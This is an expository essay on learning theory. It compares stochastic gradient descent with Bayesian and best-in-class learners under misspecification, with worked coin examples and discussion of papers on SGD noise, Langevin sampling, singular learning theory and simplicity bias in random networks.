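# Does stochastic gradient descent learn like a Bayesian, or find the best predictor in its class?

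## What a Bayesian learner, a best-in-class learner and gradient descent each do

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard method for training neural networks. Training starts from random weights. At each step, the algorithm takes a small random batch of examples, computes how the network's error on that batch would change with each weight, and moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Engineers repeat this thousands or millions of times and keep the final network.

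The cleanest theorems in learning theory are about two learners other than stochastic gradient descent (SGD). A Bayesian learner starts with a weight on every hypothesis in its class and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as data arrive. A best-in-class learner can work in any way, provided its error ends up close to that of the best hypothesis in its class. Researchers often apply results about these learners to trained networks, and whether this is justified depends on how closely SGD resembles the learner in the theorem.

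It also matters whether any available hypothesis is true. A learner's hypothesis class is the set of predictors it can output, which for a network is every function that some setting of its weights computes. The problem is realizable if this class contains the process that generates the data; otherwise, the class is misspecified. Nobody thinks that some setting of a network's weights is the process that produces English prose, so misspecification is normal for most of what people want from neural networks.

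### Two wrong hypotheses about a coin

An example with two hypotheses about a coin illustrates most of the important points. One hypothesis gives heads a probability of 0.8, and the other gives it 0.1. The coin is actually fair, so neither hypothesis is correct.

To compare the hypotheses, we score each prediction by its log loss, −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the outcome that occurred. Log loss is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A confident prediction has a loss near zero if it comes true and a large loss if it fails.

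| Chance of heads | Loss on heads | Loss on tails | Average loss, fair coin | KL divergence from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the truth) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.223 | 1.609 | 0.916 | 0.223 |
| 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.105 | 1.204 | 0.511 |

The last column gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of each hypothesis from the truth. For a true distribution P and a hypothesis Q, it is the average of ln(P(x)/Q(x)) over outcomes x from P. For the 0.8 coin, this is ½ ln(0.5/0.8) + ½ ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.223. The divergence is the average extra loss per flip from forecasting with Q when P is true, and it is zero only if the two agree. Even a forecaster who knows the coin is fair has an average loss of 0.693 nats per flip, so the divergence is the avoidable part of the loss. The 0.8 coin is badly wrong, but it is the best-in-class predictor, the member of the class with the lowest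 expected loss.

A Bayesian given this problem starts with a prior, which is the weight on each hypothesis before any data, here one half each. The likelihood is the probability of the data under a hypothesis, and the posterior is proportional to prior times likelihood. After one head and one tail, the likelihoods are 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the posterior puts 64% on the 0.8 coin and 36% on the 0.1 coin.

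Over a longer run, the logarithm of the odds is easier to follow. Each head adds ln 8, or 2.08 nats, in favour of 0.8, and each tail subtracts ln 4.5, or 1.50 nats. A fair coin gives heads half the time, so the log odds drift towards 0.8 by an average of 0.288 nats per flip, which is the difference between the two divergences. After 100 flips the expected log odds are about 29 nats, which corresponds to odds of roughly three trillion to one. The standard deviation is about 18 nats, however, and in some 4% of runs (those with 41 heads or fewer) the posterior favours 0.1. After 1,000 flips the chance of that is below one in a million. With more flips, the learner becomes increasingly certain of 0.8, even though the coin is fair.

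The same result holds beyond coins. For a finite class and independent observations, *The Bayesian Way* (2025) states that if every hypothesis has some prior weight and a finite divergence from the truth, and a single one is closest, the posterior probability of that one goes to 1. For infinite classes, *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves that the posterior concentrates near the points of lowest divergence, under further conditions. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, show by examples that the usual requirement, some prior weight on every neighbourhood of the target, is no longer enough when the model is wrong. When the class does contain the truth, Hutter proves in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* that the Bayesian's predictions converge to the true probabilities.

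### Three things people call Bayesian

A posterior assigns a probability to each hypothesis, and a Bayesian learner needs a way to turn those probabilities into a prediction. *Consistency Theorems for Discrete Bayesian Learning* (Poland, 2006) lists three. The learner can average the predictions of all the hypotheses, weighting each by its posterior probability, which is called Bayesian model averaging. It can draw one hypothesis at random according to the posterior probabilities and predict with that. Or it can predict with the single most probable hypothesis, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) choice.

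After one head and one tail, the three methods forecast differently. The average probability of heads is 0.64 × 0.8 + 0.36 × 0.1 = 0.548. The most probable hypothesis gives 0.8. A random draw gives 0.8 in 64% of cases and 0.1 in the rest.

*The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) argues that what distinguishes a Bayesian approach is averaging over parameters instead of optimizing them, not the prior or Bayes' rule. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) points out that this choice matters less when the posterior is sharp. After 1,000 flips of our coin, practically all the posterior probability is on 0.8 and the three forecasters agree. When a network has many more parameters than training examples, a huge variety of parameter settings fit the data about equally well, so the posterior is spread out and the choice matters more.

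One run of SGD returns one network, so it can resemble a posterior draw or the most probable hypothesis, but it is not an average over networks, whatever form its noise takes. A posterior draw also differs from the most probable hypothesis. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), a posterior draw lands near a given minimum of the loss with probability proportional to the evidence for that minimum, which is higher for broader and deeper minima. A broad minimum can therefore have more evidence than a narrow, slightly deeper one. The paper gives this as the reason a single draw often has lower test error than the weights with the lowest training cost.

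### A bound that needs no true hypothesis

The model average has a guarantee that makes no use of realizability, and its proof takes two lines. Write w(h) for the prior weight of hypothesis h and h(x₁…xₙ) for the probability that h assigns to a whole sequence of outcomes. Let M(x₁…xₙ) be the probability that the average assigns to the same sequence, with the sum below running over all hypotheses g in the class. Then for any h in the class:

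M(x₁…xₙ) = Σ w(g) · g(x₁…xₙ) ≥ w(h) · h(x₁…xₙ)

−ln M(x₁…xₙ) ≤ −ln h(x₁…xₙ) + ln(1/w(h))

The first line holds because a sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them. Taking logarithms and changing the sign gives the second line. Its left side is the average's total log loss, because when the weights are updated by Bayes' rule after every outcome, the probabilities the average gives to the successive outcomes multiply to M. In the coin example, the average first gives heads a probability of 0.45 and then, after a head, gives tails 0.278. The product is 0.125, which equals ½ × 0.16 + ½ × 0.09.

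So the average's total loss exceeds that of any hypothesis h by at most ln(1/w(h)). Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) give the same derivation in an appendix to *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*. They describe the result as a bound on regret, which is a learner's total loss over a sequence minus the total loss of a fixed comparison predictor. The derivation assumes nothing about where the sequence came from, so the bound holds even if an adversary chose it.

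For the two coins the regret against the better one is at most ln 2, or 0.693 nats, and that is the total for the whole sequence, whether it has a hundred flips or a million. But the comparison is with members of the class. Over 100 flips the Bayesian expects to lose about 92 nats and a forecaster who knows the coin is fair about 69, and the gap keeps growing by 0.223 nats a flip. (A fixed blend of the two coins could predict 0.5 exactly, though Bayes' rule does not stay with that blend.)

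With infinitely many hypotheses, the bound may not apply directly, because a continuous prior gives no single setting positive weight. Misspecification may still add little regret. *Sequential prediction under log-loss and misspecification* (2021) studies d-dimensional Gaussians with unknown mean and finds that regret in the misspecified case approaches that in the well-specified case as the sequence grows. The worst-case regret over individual sequences is higher by only a constant, d/2.

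This bound covers only the posterior average of the predictions. Because −ln is convex, the expected loss of a random posterior draw is at least the loss of that average on every outcome, and often more. The best-known Bayesian guarantee for misspecified classes therefore applies to a learner that averages over the posterior, which is the one kind of Bayesian learner a single SGD run cannot be.

The other limit is that the bound concerns log loss, while a user may care about mistakes. *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification* relates the two. When a Bayesian classifier picks the wrong one of two labels, it has given the right label a probability of at most one half, so its log loss on that example is at least one bit. Its number of mistakes therefore can't exceed its total log loss in bits. But if the best classifier in the class errs on 10% of examples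 and states its confidence correctly, its log loss is about 0.47 bits per example, so this argument only caps the Bayesian's error rate near 47%. The paper's main finding is that a Bayesian with a wrong model can keep making more mistakes than the best classifier in the class, even with unlimited data.

### Competing with the best hypothesis available

The other tradition, agnostic learning, uses no priors or posteriors and judges a learner against the best predictor in its class. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) traces it to Haussler and to Kearns and colleagues, who wanted a model of learning for noisy examples and for problems with no underlying target rule. Let OPT be the expected loss of the best-in-class predictor on the true data distribution. For any distribution, an agnostic learner given enough examples must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return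 a predictor whose expected loss is at most OPT + ε. For yes-or-no classification with error rate as the loss, the number of examples needed is on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², where d is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way.

OPT, the loss of the best predictor in the class, can be high. For the two coins it is 0.916 nats per flip, and a learner that reaches that loss satisfies the definition.

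The obvious way to be an agnostic learner is to pick the hypothesis with the lowest loss on the training sample. This works for a finite class. Suppose the sample is large enough that every hypothesis's training loss is within ε/2 of its true expected loss. Then the chosen hypothesis has a true loss at most ε/2 above its training loss. Its training loss is no higher than that of the best-in-class predictor, which is at most ε/2 above OPT. The total excess is therefore at most ε. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and the class has N members, 2 ln(2N/δ)/ε² independent examples are enough for this to hold with probability at least 1 − δ. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) accordingly states as a theorem that every finite class is agnostically learnable.

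With a million hypotheses, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that formula gives a sample size of about 15,000. Networks with a million 32-bit weights also form a finite class, but N is 2 to the power of 32 million, so the sample size rises to about 18 billion. With fewer examples, the argument does not guarantee that training loss is close to true loss for every network in the class.

A predictor that stores the training examples with their labels and guesses at random on everything else has zero training error but does no better than chance on new examples. Large networks can do much the same. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, describe a well-known 2016 experiment in which researchers replaced the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with random ones. SGD still reached zero training error, with only a moderate increase in computation, although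 no rule can predict random labels on new photographs better than chance. So for correctly labelled photographs, too, the class contains networks that fit every training image and fail on nearly all the others. Training error can't be used to tell these apart from networks that also predict well on new photographs. If SGD nonetheless finds networks that predict well, the explanation must lie in its implicit bias (its preference for some perfect fits over others) or in how the network's weights map onto functions.

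Even where fitting the sample as well as possible achieves the agnostic goal, it is not always the best way to do well on new data. *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2024) shows that when the best hypothesis has error rate τ, any learner that must output a member of the class has excess error worse than optimal by a modest factor of √ln(1/τ).

### Where gradient descent fits

SGD needs a continuous parameter to adjust, so it cannot be applied to a class of two separate coins. Suppose instead that the class contains all possible coins, with the chance of heads written as p = 1/(1 + e^−θ) for a single parameter θ, and that each batch is one flip. SGD subtracts the step size η times the gradient of the log loss from θ, so θ rises by η(1 − p) after a head and falls by ηp after a tail. The algorithm has no explicit prior, and it keeps no weights on rival hypotheses and no record of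 past flips other than θ.

On a fair coin, p moves close to 0.5. If η stays fixed at 0.1, p never settles and keeps wandering around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.06. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) describes the same behaviour in general. With a constant step, SGD moves towards an optimum and then bounces around it, whereas the traditional method shrinks the step so that the weights converge. The spread of SGD depends on the step size and does not shrink as flips accumulate, so it resembles uncertainty only a little. A posterior based on the same flips would have a standard deviation of about 0.05 after 100 flips and 0.005 after 10,000.

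A single trained network can still predict like a Bayesian average when the best predictor for its training data is such an average. Genewein and colleagues trained networks on many sequences of coin flips in which the coin's bias changed at hidden moments. The predictor with the lowest expected log loss on such data is a Bayesian average over the possible moments of change and biases. An LSTM, a recurrent network with memory, came to match the exact Bayesian algorithm on new sequences of the same kind. SGD still produced only one setting of the weights, and the averaging takes place in the network's activations as it reads a sequence. According to Genewein and colleagues, this requires that some setting of the weights represent the Bayesian predictor and that training converge to that setting. The match also depends on the data. A transformer trained on sequences of 256 flips predicted poorly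 from step 256 onward on an example sequence of 512 flips.

In that experiment, the best-in-class predictor and the Bayesian average were the same, and training came close to both. None of this is guaranteed for networks in general, and the question of what SGD resembles splits into three questions.

SGD would roughly sample a posterior if its noise had the right strength and were the same in all directions and at all points of the weight space. Mingard and colleagues compare SGD with Bayesian sampling in terms of functions. They ask whether training ends at a given function about as often as Bayes' rule would select it from networks with random weights.

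When no predictor in the class is true, does SGD reach the best one, or come within a small ε of it?

SGD may instead stop at a point that depends on its own dynamics and that neither theory predicts. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously: the noise of SGD varies with direction and position, the loss of a network has many degenerate directions, along which it stays flat, and SGD can get stuck along one of them where a Bayesian learner would not.

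## Gradient noise as posterior sampling: the quadratic loss and beyond

SGD with a constant step size keeps moving around a minimum, so the weights at a random moment in this phase are a random draw from some distribution. If that distribution is close to the posterior, SGD is an approximate Bayesian sampler.

*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, by Stephan Mandt, Matthew Hoffman and David Blei, compares the two distributions for a minimum that looks like a quadratic bowl, where both have exact formulas.

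### The spread of SGD in a quadratic bowl

Let L(θ) be the average loss over N training examples, with its minimum at θ = 0. Near the minimum, L(θ) is a constant plus ½θᵀAθ, where A is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that gives the curvature of the loss in each direction. The gradient from a batch of B examples is Aθ plus a random error with covariance C/B, where C is the covariance of single-example gradients.

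One step of SGD therefore multiplies θ by (I − ηA) and adds an independent error with covariance η²C/B. Once the spread of the weights has stopped changing, its covariance Σ must be the same before and after a step:

Σ = (I − ηA) Σ (I − ηA) + η²C/B

Multiplying out, cancelling Σ and dividing by η leaves one term, ηAΣA, that is negligible when the steps are small. Without it:

AΣ + ΣA = (η/B) C

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei derive this equation by replacing the discrete steps with a continuous Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, the standard model of a particle on a spring under random kicks. Its stationary distribution is Gaussian. They assume that the gradient noise is Gaussian, that C is constant, that the steps are small and that the loss is quadratic in the region the weights reach, but say these assumptions often fail early in training. In a linear regression on wine-quality data, the measured covariance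 of SGD's weights closely matched the equation.

The posterior is proportional to exp(−N·L(θ)) if L is the log loss and includes the prior as a penalty. When L is quadratic, the posterior is also a Gaussian centred on the minimum, with covariance A⁻¹/N, so the two distributions differ only in their spread.

When the model is correct and the sample is large, a standard identity in statistics gives C = A: the single-example gradients vary most in the directions where the loss curves most. Then Σ = (η/2B)·I solves the equation, as substitution confirms. SGD spreads equally in every direction, while the posterior is wide where the loss is flat and narrow where it is steep. (The coin in the previous section is the one-parameter case. With η = 0.1 and B = 1, the formula gives θ a standard deviation of 0.22, which is the 0.06 in p.)

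Take two directions with curvatures 1 and 100, N = 10,000 examples and batches of B = 100.

| Variance of the weights | Curvature 1 | Curvature 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |
| SGD, η = 0.001 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| SGD, best single step size (η ≈ 0.0004) | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| SGD with a separate step size for each direction | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |

At η = 0.001, SGD's variance is 20 times too small in the flat direction and 5 times too large in the steep one. No single step size fixes both. Matching the variance in the flat direction requires η = 0.02, but then each update multiplies the steep coordinate by 1 − 0.02 × 100 = −1, so it never shrinks and SGD has no stationary distribution. The third row uses the step size that Mandt, Hoffman and Blei prove minimizes the KL divergence of SGD's distribution from the posterior. At that step size, the variance is nearly right in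 the steep direction but 50 times too small in the flat one.

The last row uses preconditioning, which replaces the number η with a matrix H. With H = (2B/N)·C⁻¹, the stationary distribution is exactly the posterior. In the example, this means a step size of 0.02 in the flat direction and 0.0002 in the steep one. But the number of entries in H is the square of the number of weights, so a network with a million weights needs a trillion entries. A diagonal H is small enough to use, but it gives the exact posterior only if C is diagonal too.

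If the model is wrong, C and A can differ. In a single direction with curvature a and gradient variance c, SGD's variance is ηc/(2aB), while the posterior's is 1/(Na) and does not depend on c. Suppose a linear regression assumes noise of variance 1 when the noise in the data has variance 4. The curvature depends only on the inputs and the assumed variance, so A stays the same, but C becomes 4A. SGD's variance rises from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁵ in both directions, and the posterior's does not change. The posterior is therefore overconfident, because the best-fitting weights would vary across fresh datasets with four times the posterior variance. SGD's spread does respond to this kind of misspecification, although it still has the wrong shape. The proof that preconditioning gives the exact posterior does not need C = A, so under a wrong model preconditioned SGD has the same overconfident spread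 as the posterior.

The mean of both distributions stays at the minimum of the training loss. If that minimum is global, it approaches the best-in-class predictor as data accumulate.

### Langevin dynamics, which does sample the posterior

A different change to the algorithm gives posterior samples without any matrix. Langevin dynamics follows the gradient of the full training loss and adds Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction. Write F(θ) = N·L(θ) for the total loss. In continuous time the weights follow

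dθ = −∇F dt + √(2T) dW

where W is Brownian motion and T is a number called the temperature. To find the stationary distribution, imagine a great many copies of the network in training at once, with density p(θ). The gradient moves copies downhill, a flow of −p∇F. The noise moves them from crowded regions to empty ones, a flow of −T∇p. If the two flows cancel at every point, the density stops changing. That condition is p∇F + T∇p = 0, and its solution is p ∝ exp(−F/T). At T = 1 this is the posterior, and nothing in the argument requires a quadratic loss.

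In the two-direction example, Langevin noise is equally strong in both directions, but the pull towards the minimum is 100 times stronger in the steep one, so the parameter variance there is 100 times smaller, matching the posterior. With ordinary SGD and a correct model, the noise variance is also 100 times larger in the steep direction, so the parameter variance is the same in both directions.

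With a flat prior and a temperature T other than 1, Langevin dynamics samples a tempered posterior, which raises the likelihood to the power κ = 1/T. A κ below 1 gives the data less weight than Bayes' rule does, and some statisticians choose such a κ on purpose when they distrust the model. SGD in the example corresponds to κ = 20 in the flat direction and κ = 0.2 in the steep one, so it isn't sampling a tempered posterior either.

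In practice, Langevin sampling takes finite steps, and using batches brings back gradient noise. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei show that Langevin sampling with batches and a constant step size gives too wide a distribution. Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, avoid the batch noise by computing every gradient on the full training set. They wanted to calculate the distribution of trained two-layer networks, and this method, unlike ordinary SGD, gives a known distribution as the step size goes to zero, with weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) acting as a Gaussian prior.

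### The noise scale and the evidence for a minimum

*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, by Samuel Smith and Quoc Le, proposes that SGD's noise might favour the same minima as the posterior, even if SGD has the wrong distribution within one minimum. Smith and Le acknowledge that SGD's noise, unlike Langevin noise, varies with direction and position. But earlier experiments had found that small batches steer training away from sharp minima, much as Langevin noise does.

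For a minimum θ₀ where the total loss has curvatures h₁, h₂, … and the weight penalty has strength r, the logarithm of the evidence, which governs how often a posterior draw lands there, is approximately

−F(θ₀) − ½ Σ ln(hᵢ/r)

The first term favors deeper minima, and the second favors broader ones. If one minimum is 100 times flatter than another along a single direction, it gains ½ ln 100, or 2.3 nats, which offsets a total training loss that much higher.

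Smith and Le measure the strength of SGD's noise by the noise scale g ≈ ηN/B. For a quadratic loss and a correct model, SGD's variance in a direction of curvature a is ag/2 times the posterior's. In the example, g is 0.1, which gives the factors of 0.05 and 5 found above.

If noise trades depth against breadth, an intermediate amount should be best, and the best batch size should grow in proportion to ηN. Smith and Le trained a network with one hidden layer of 800 units on 1,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits. With the step size at 1, test accuracy peaked at an intermediate batch size, and below about 10 images per batch the network could not train. The best batch size grew in proportion to the step size over two orders of magnitude, and in proportion to the number of training images once there were more than about 20,000. A weight penalty considerably reduced the advantage of small batches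 over full-batch training.

These results are good evidence that the noise affects which minimum SGD finds and that ηN/B measures its strength. They are weaker evidence for posterior sampling, because any theory in which noise helps up to a point and its strength depends on ηN/B predicts the same scaling. Smith and Le could not compute the Bayesian evidence for the minima of their network. They computed it for a logistic regression, where it tracked test loss closely, but that model has only one minimum, so it can't show whether SGD tends to find minima with higher Bayesian evidence.

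### Noise that keeps the weights circulating

In Langevin dynamics the two flows cancel at every point. A density can also stay constant without this cancellation, just as the water level in a basin can stay constant while the water circulates. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017) argue in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles* that SGD on deep networks is in such a state.

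Chaudhari and Soatto write SGD's stationary distribution as exp(−Φ/τ), where τ = η/(2B) and Φ depends on the network and the data. They prove that Φ equals the training loss if and only if the gradient noise is equal in all directions. Otherwise SGD behaves as if it were sampling with a different loss, and the weights it visits most often need not be minima, or even saddle points, of the training loss. Φ then accounts for only part of the force on the weights. They assume that the remaining force has zero divergence, in which case it drives the weights around closed loops. They illustrate this with a two-well landscape, in which a strong enough rotating force keeps the weights circling the saddle between the wells. They chose that force by hand instead of deriving it from a data set, so the example shows only that such behaviour is possible.

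Unequal noise alone does not produce circulation, however. In the quadratic bowl with C = A, the noise variance differs by a factor of 100 between the two directions, yet the flows cancel everywhere. For a quadratic loss with constant noise, circulation occurs exactly when AC ≠ CA, meaning that the curvature and the noise have different principal axes. Since C = A for a correct model, circulation in a quadratic bowl would be a sign of misspecification or a small sample.

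In the small networks that Chaudhari and Soatto measured, the noise was very far from equal. Its covariance matrix had a rank between 0.3% and 2% of its dimension, so in nearly all directions there was almost no noise. Such a matrix has no inverse, and the preconditioner C⁻¹ does not exist for it. (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei assume full rank, and suggest adding a little artificial noise where it fails.)

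The evidence for the loops is less direct. Chaudhari and Soatto trained a small network on digit images shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels for 100,000 passes through the data, and took the Fourier transform of the weight changes from one pass to the next. The spectrum had no sharp peaks, but it had more power at low frequencies than the flat spectrum Brownian motion would produce. The weights also stayed correlated over very long lags. Circulation would explain these results, but so would a slow drift along flat directions in a network that had not yet reached its stationary state. The size of the full gradient was still falling, by a factor of about three over the whole run.

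### Minima that are not bowls

A more basic objection to the quadratic analysis is that the minima of neural networks are not quadratic bowls. A common type of artificial neuron, the ReLU, outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling all the weights into such a neuron and halving all the weights out of it leaves the network's function unchanged, so every minimum extends along directions in which the loss is constant. Along these directions the curvature is zero, so A has no inverse and the formula A⁻¹/N gives an infinite variance.

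Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed with students and collaborators, is a theory of Bayesian statistics for models of this kind. It measures a minimum by volume instead of curvature. For a minimum w*, let V(ε) be the volume, measured by the prior, of nearby weights whose expected loss is within ε of the loss at w*. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks like ε^λ, up to a logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient.

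In a bowl with curvature a, the loss stays within ε of its minimum for |θ| < √(2ε/a). Each direction therefore contributes a factor of √ε, and d directions give λ = d/2. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, an interview by Filan, the University of Melbourne mathematician Daniel Murfet gives the example of a model with ten weights, only eight of which affect the loss, as a sum of eight squares. Then λ is 8/2 = 4 instead of 5. λ can also be less than half the number of directions that affect the loss. If the loss is θ⁴ in a single direction, it stays within ε of its minimum for |θ| < ε^¼, and λ is ¼.

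Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, set out what this means for the posterior. With N examples, the negative logarithm of the posterior mass near w* is, apart from smaller terms and a constant common to all minima,

N·L(w*) + λ ln N

Suppose two minima have coefficients 4 and 5, and N is 10,000. If they fit equally well, the first gets about 10,000 times as much posterior mass. The second can make up for this if its loss is lower by ln(10,000)/10,000, or about 0.0009 nats per example. The required difference in loss shrinks with more data, so the posterior can jump from a simple, less accurate solution to a complex, more accurate one.

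All of this concerns the posterior, and applying it to SGD takes a further argument. Murfet told Filan that it is not yet rigorously justified to expect similar jumps during SGD training. Cullen and colleagues separate the two questions in their study of grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples early but starts to predict well on new ones only much later. They use λ to determine which solution the posterior favors, and treat the timing of the move to that solution as a matter of SGD's dynamics.

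### A tempered posterior for degenerate minima

In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) try to supply the missing argument. They treat late training as diffusion through a porous material whose pores are the regions of low loss. The material slows a particle, so its distance from the start grows more slowly than the square root of time, the rate for Brownian motion. In their theory, the distance grows as time to the power d_s/(2λ), where the spectral dimension d_s measures how fast the particle reaches new volume.

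From this they derive a local steady state proportional to exp(−γL/D), where γ is the learning rate and D is a diffusion coefficient. The likelihood is exp(−N·L), so the steady state is the likelihood raised to the power γ/(ND), which makes it a tempered posterior apart from the prior. Because D depends on λ, which varies by region, SGD gives more weight to some regions than the posterior does. Hennick and De Baerdemacker attribute the difference to what SGD can reach in practice.

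The result assumes large batches, a small learning rate, a λ that is roughly constant within the region, and a steady state. The abstract on the conference site qualifies the last assumption with "(if it exists)". An appendix shows that if the weights can move without limit, even a small steady drift in them would rule out a steady state.

The weakest step is replacing the noise covariance matrix, which differs between directions, with the single number D. Hennick and De Baerdemacker justify it by showing that the matrix gets arbitrarily close to a multiple of the identity as the learning rate falls or the batch grows. But this happens because the whole matrix shrinks towards zero. The ratios between directions, which determine the shape of the distribution, stay the same. In the two-direction bowl, cutting η by a factor of 1,000 makes all the noise tiny, but SGD's variance is still equal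 in both directions while the posterior's differs by a factor of 100.

Their first experiments measure how far weights move. For three small language models that continued training for 1,000 steps, a power law fitted the distance well (r² = 0.98), with exponents of 0.32 to 0.49. One model, with nominally a million weights, had an estimated λ of 32, compared with 500,000 for a regular model of that size. The gap shows how degenerate the minima are, but the experiments are a weaker test of the diffusion theory. Hennick and De Baerdemacker computed d_s from the fitted exponent, so their finding that d_s never exceeds λ only restates that the exponents are at most one half. The language models also trained on batches of 16, although the theory assumes large ones.

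A second experiment compares SGD with the posterior directly. Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons 500 times from different random initial weights, on 512 points that form two interlocking crescents. They approximated the posterior by Langevin sampling, grouped the solutions from both methods into clusters, and compared the share of each method's solutions that fell in each cluster. SGD landed in one cluster more often than the posterior samples did. After they corrected for the tempering, the shares were nearly the same, with a KL divergence of 0.009 and a Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric measure based on KL) of 0.003.

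Two choices made this agreement easier to reach. First, the Langevin runs started from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and lowest λ and took very small steps, so they were unlikely to find posterior mass in places that SGD never visits. Second, the correction D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s) contains a free length scale ξ, and Hennick and De Baerdemacker set it to 0.5 after comparing how well different values fitted SGD's distribution. This choice matters because D rises with λ when ξ is below 1 and falls with λ when ξ is above 1. The experiment therefore supports a local claim that fitting one number can reconcile SGD with the posterior among the solutions SGD already finds.

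The comparisons so far are between distributions over weights. Many different weights compute the same function, so SGD's distribution could differ from the Bayesian posterior over weights and still match it over functions, which is the comparison Mingard and colleagues make.

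## Which functions random networks compute, and the error bounds that follow

The parameter-function map takes each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes with them. A probability distribution over weights therefore gives a distribution over functions. P(f) is the probability that a network with random weights computes the function f. P is a Bayesian prior because it depends on the architecture and the distribution of the initial weights, but not on the data.

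P is not uniform, even for a single neuron. Suppose the neuron takes one input x, equal to 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if wx + b is positive and 0 otherwise, with w and b drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The output at x = 0 depends on the sign of b, and the output at x = 1 on the sign of w + b. Since b and w + b have a correlation of 1/√2, their signs agree with probability 3/4. The two constant functions therefore each have probability 3/8, while "copy x" and "reverse x" each have probability 1/8.

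### A network with seven inputs

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) measured P(f) for a larger network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 combinations, so each function is a list of 128 outputs. There are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) such lists, and the network can compute almost all of them. Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled up to ten billion settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared.

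In ten billion draws, the frequencies of the functions followed Zipf's law, under which the r-th most common function has a probability proportional to 1/r. The formula 1/(88.7r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2¹²⁸, fitted the counts with no adjustable parameters. Under this formula, the most common function accounts for about 1% of draws. If all functions were equally likely, almost certainly none would have appeared twice. If the law holds for every function, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolated, because ten billion draws are too few to measure probabilities much below 10⁻¹⁰.

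To measure complexity, they wrote each function as a string of 128 bits and applied Lempel–Ziv compression, which splits a string into words that have not appeared earlier in it, so a regular string produces few words. All the high-probability functions had low complexity by this measure. Measuring complexity by the size of the smallest logical formula for each function gave a similar result, and changing the distribution of the weights had little effect.

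A coding argument explains part of this. Anyone who knows the architecture and the distribution of the weights can work out every P(f) and give each function a codeword of about log₂(1/P(f)) bits. If the architecture has a short description, a probable function must therefore have one too. Valle Pérez and colleagues use the bound P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f)+b), where K(f) approximates the length of the shortest program that outputs f, and a and b do not depend on f. The bound only rules out functions that are both complex and probable. It would also hold if every function were equally probable, so the evidence for a bias comes from experiments.

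### Changing the bias

Networks biased towards simple functions also predict well, but that does not show that the bias is the reason. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested this by varying the bias in ten-layer networks with tanh neurons, which have a smooth S-shaped response. In these networks, unlike in ReLU networks, the bias weakens as the standard deviation of the initial weights grows.

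Each network was trained on 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no errors on them, then tested on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit each training set. When the target function was simple, networks with a standard deviation of 8 made far more test errors than networks with a standard deviation of 1. When the target was very complex, both did badly. A learner that picked uniformly at random from the functions that fit the training set did no better than chance.

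Even the weaker bias made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. But the number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If P(f) falls as 2^−K, the two effects cancel and random networks compute functions of every complexity about equally often, which is close to what Mingard and colleagues measured at a standard deviation of 1. If P(f) falls slightly more slowly, as 2^(−0.9K), the functions of complexity 120 are together about 1,000 times as likely as those of complexity 20, and a random network that fits the data usually computes a complex function.

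The experiment has a confound, because training starts from the initial weights, so a larger standard deviation may change the course of training as well as the prior. Mingard and colleagues therefore predicted the results from the prior and the data alone, multiplying the prior probability of each level of complexity by an estimate of how well functions at that level fit the data. The predictions reproduced the main trends in the trained networks' complexity at both settings, so the course of training is less likely to be the main cause.

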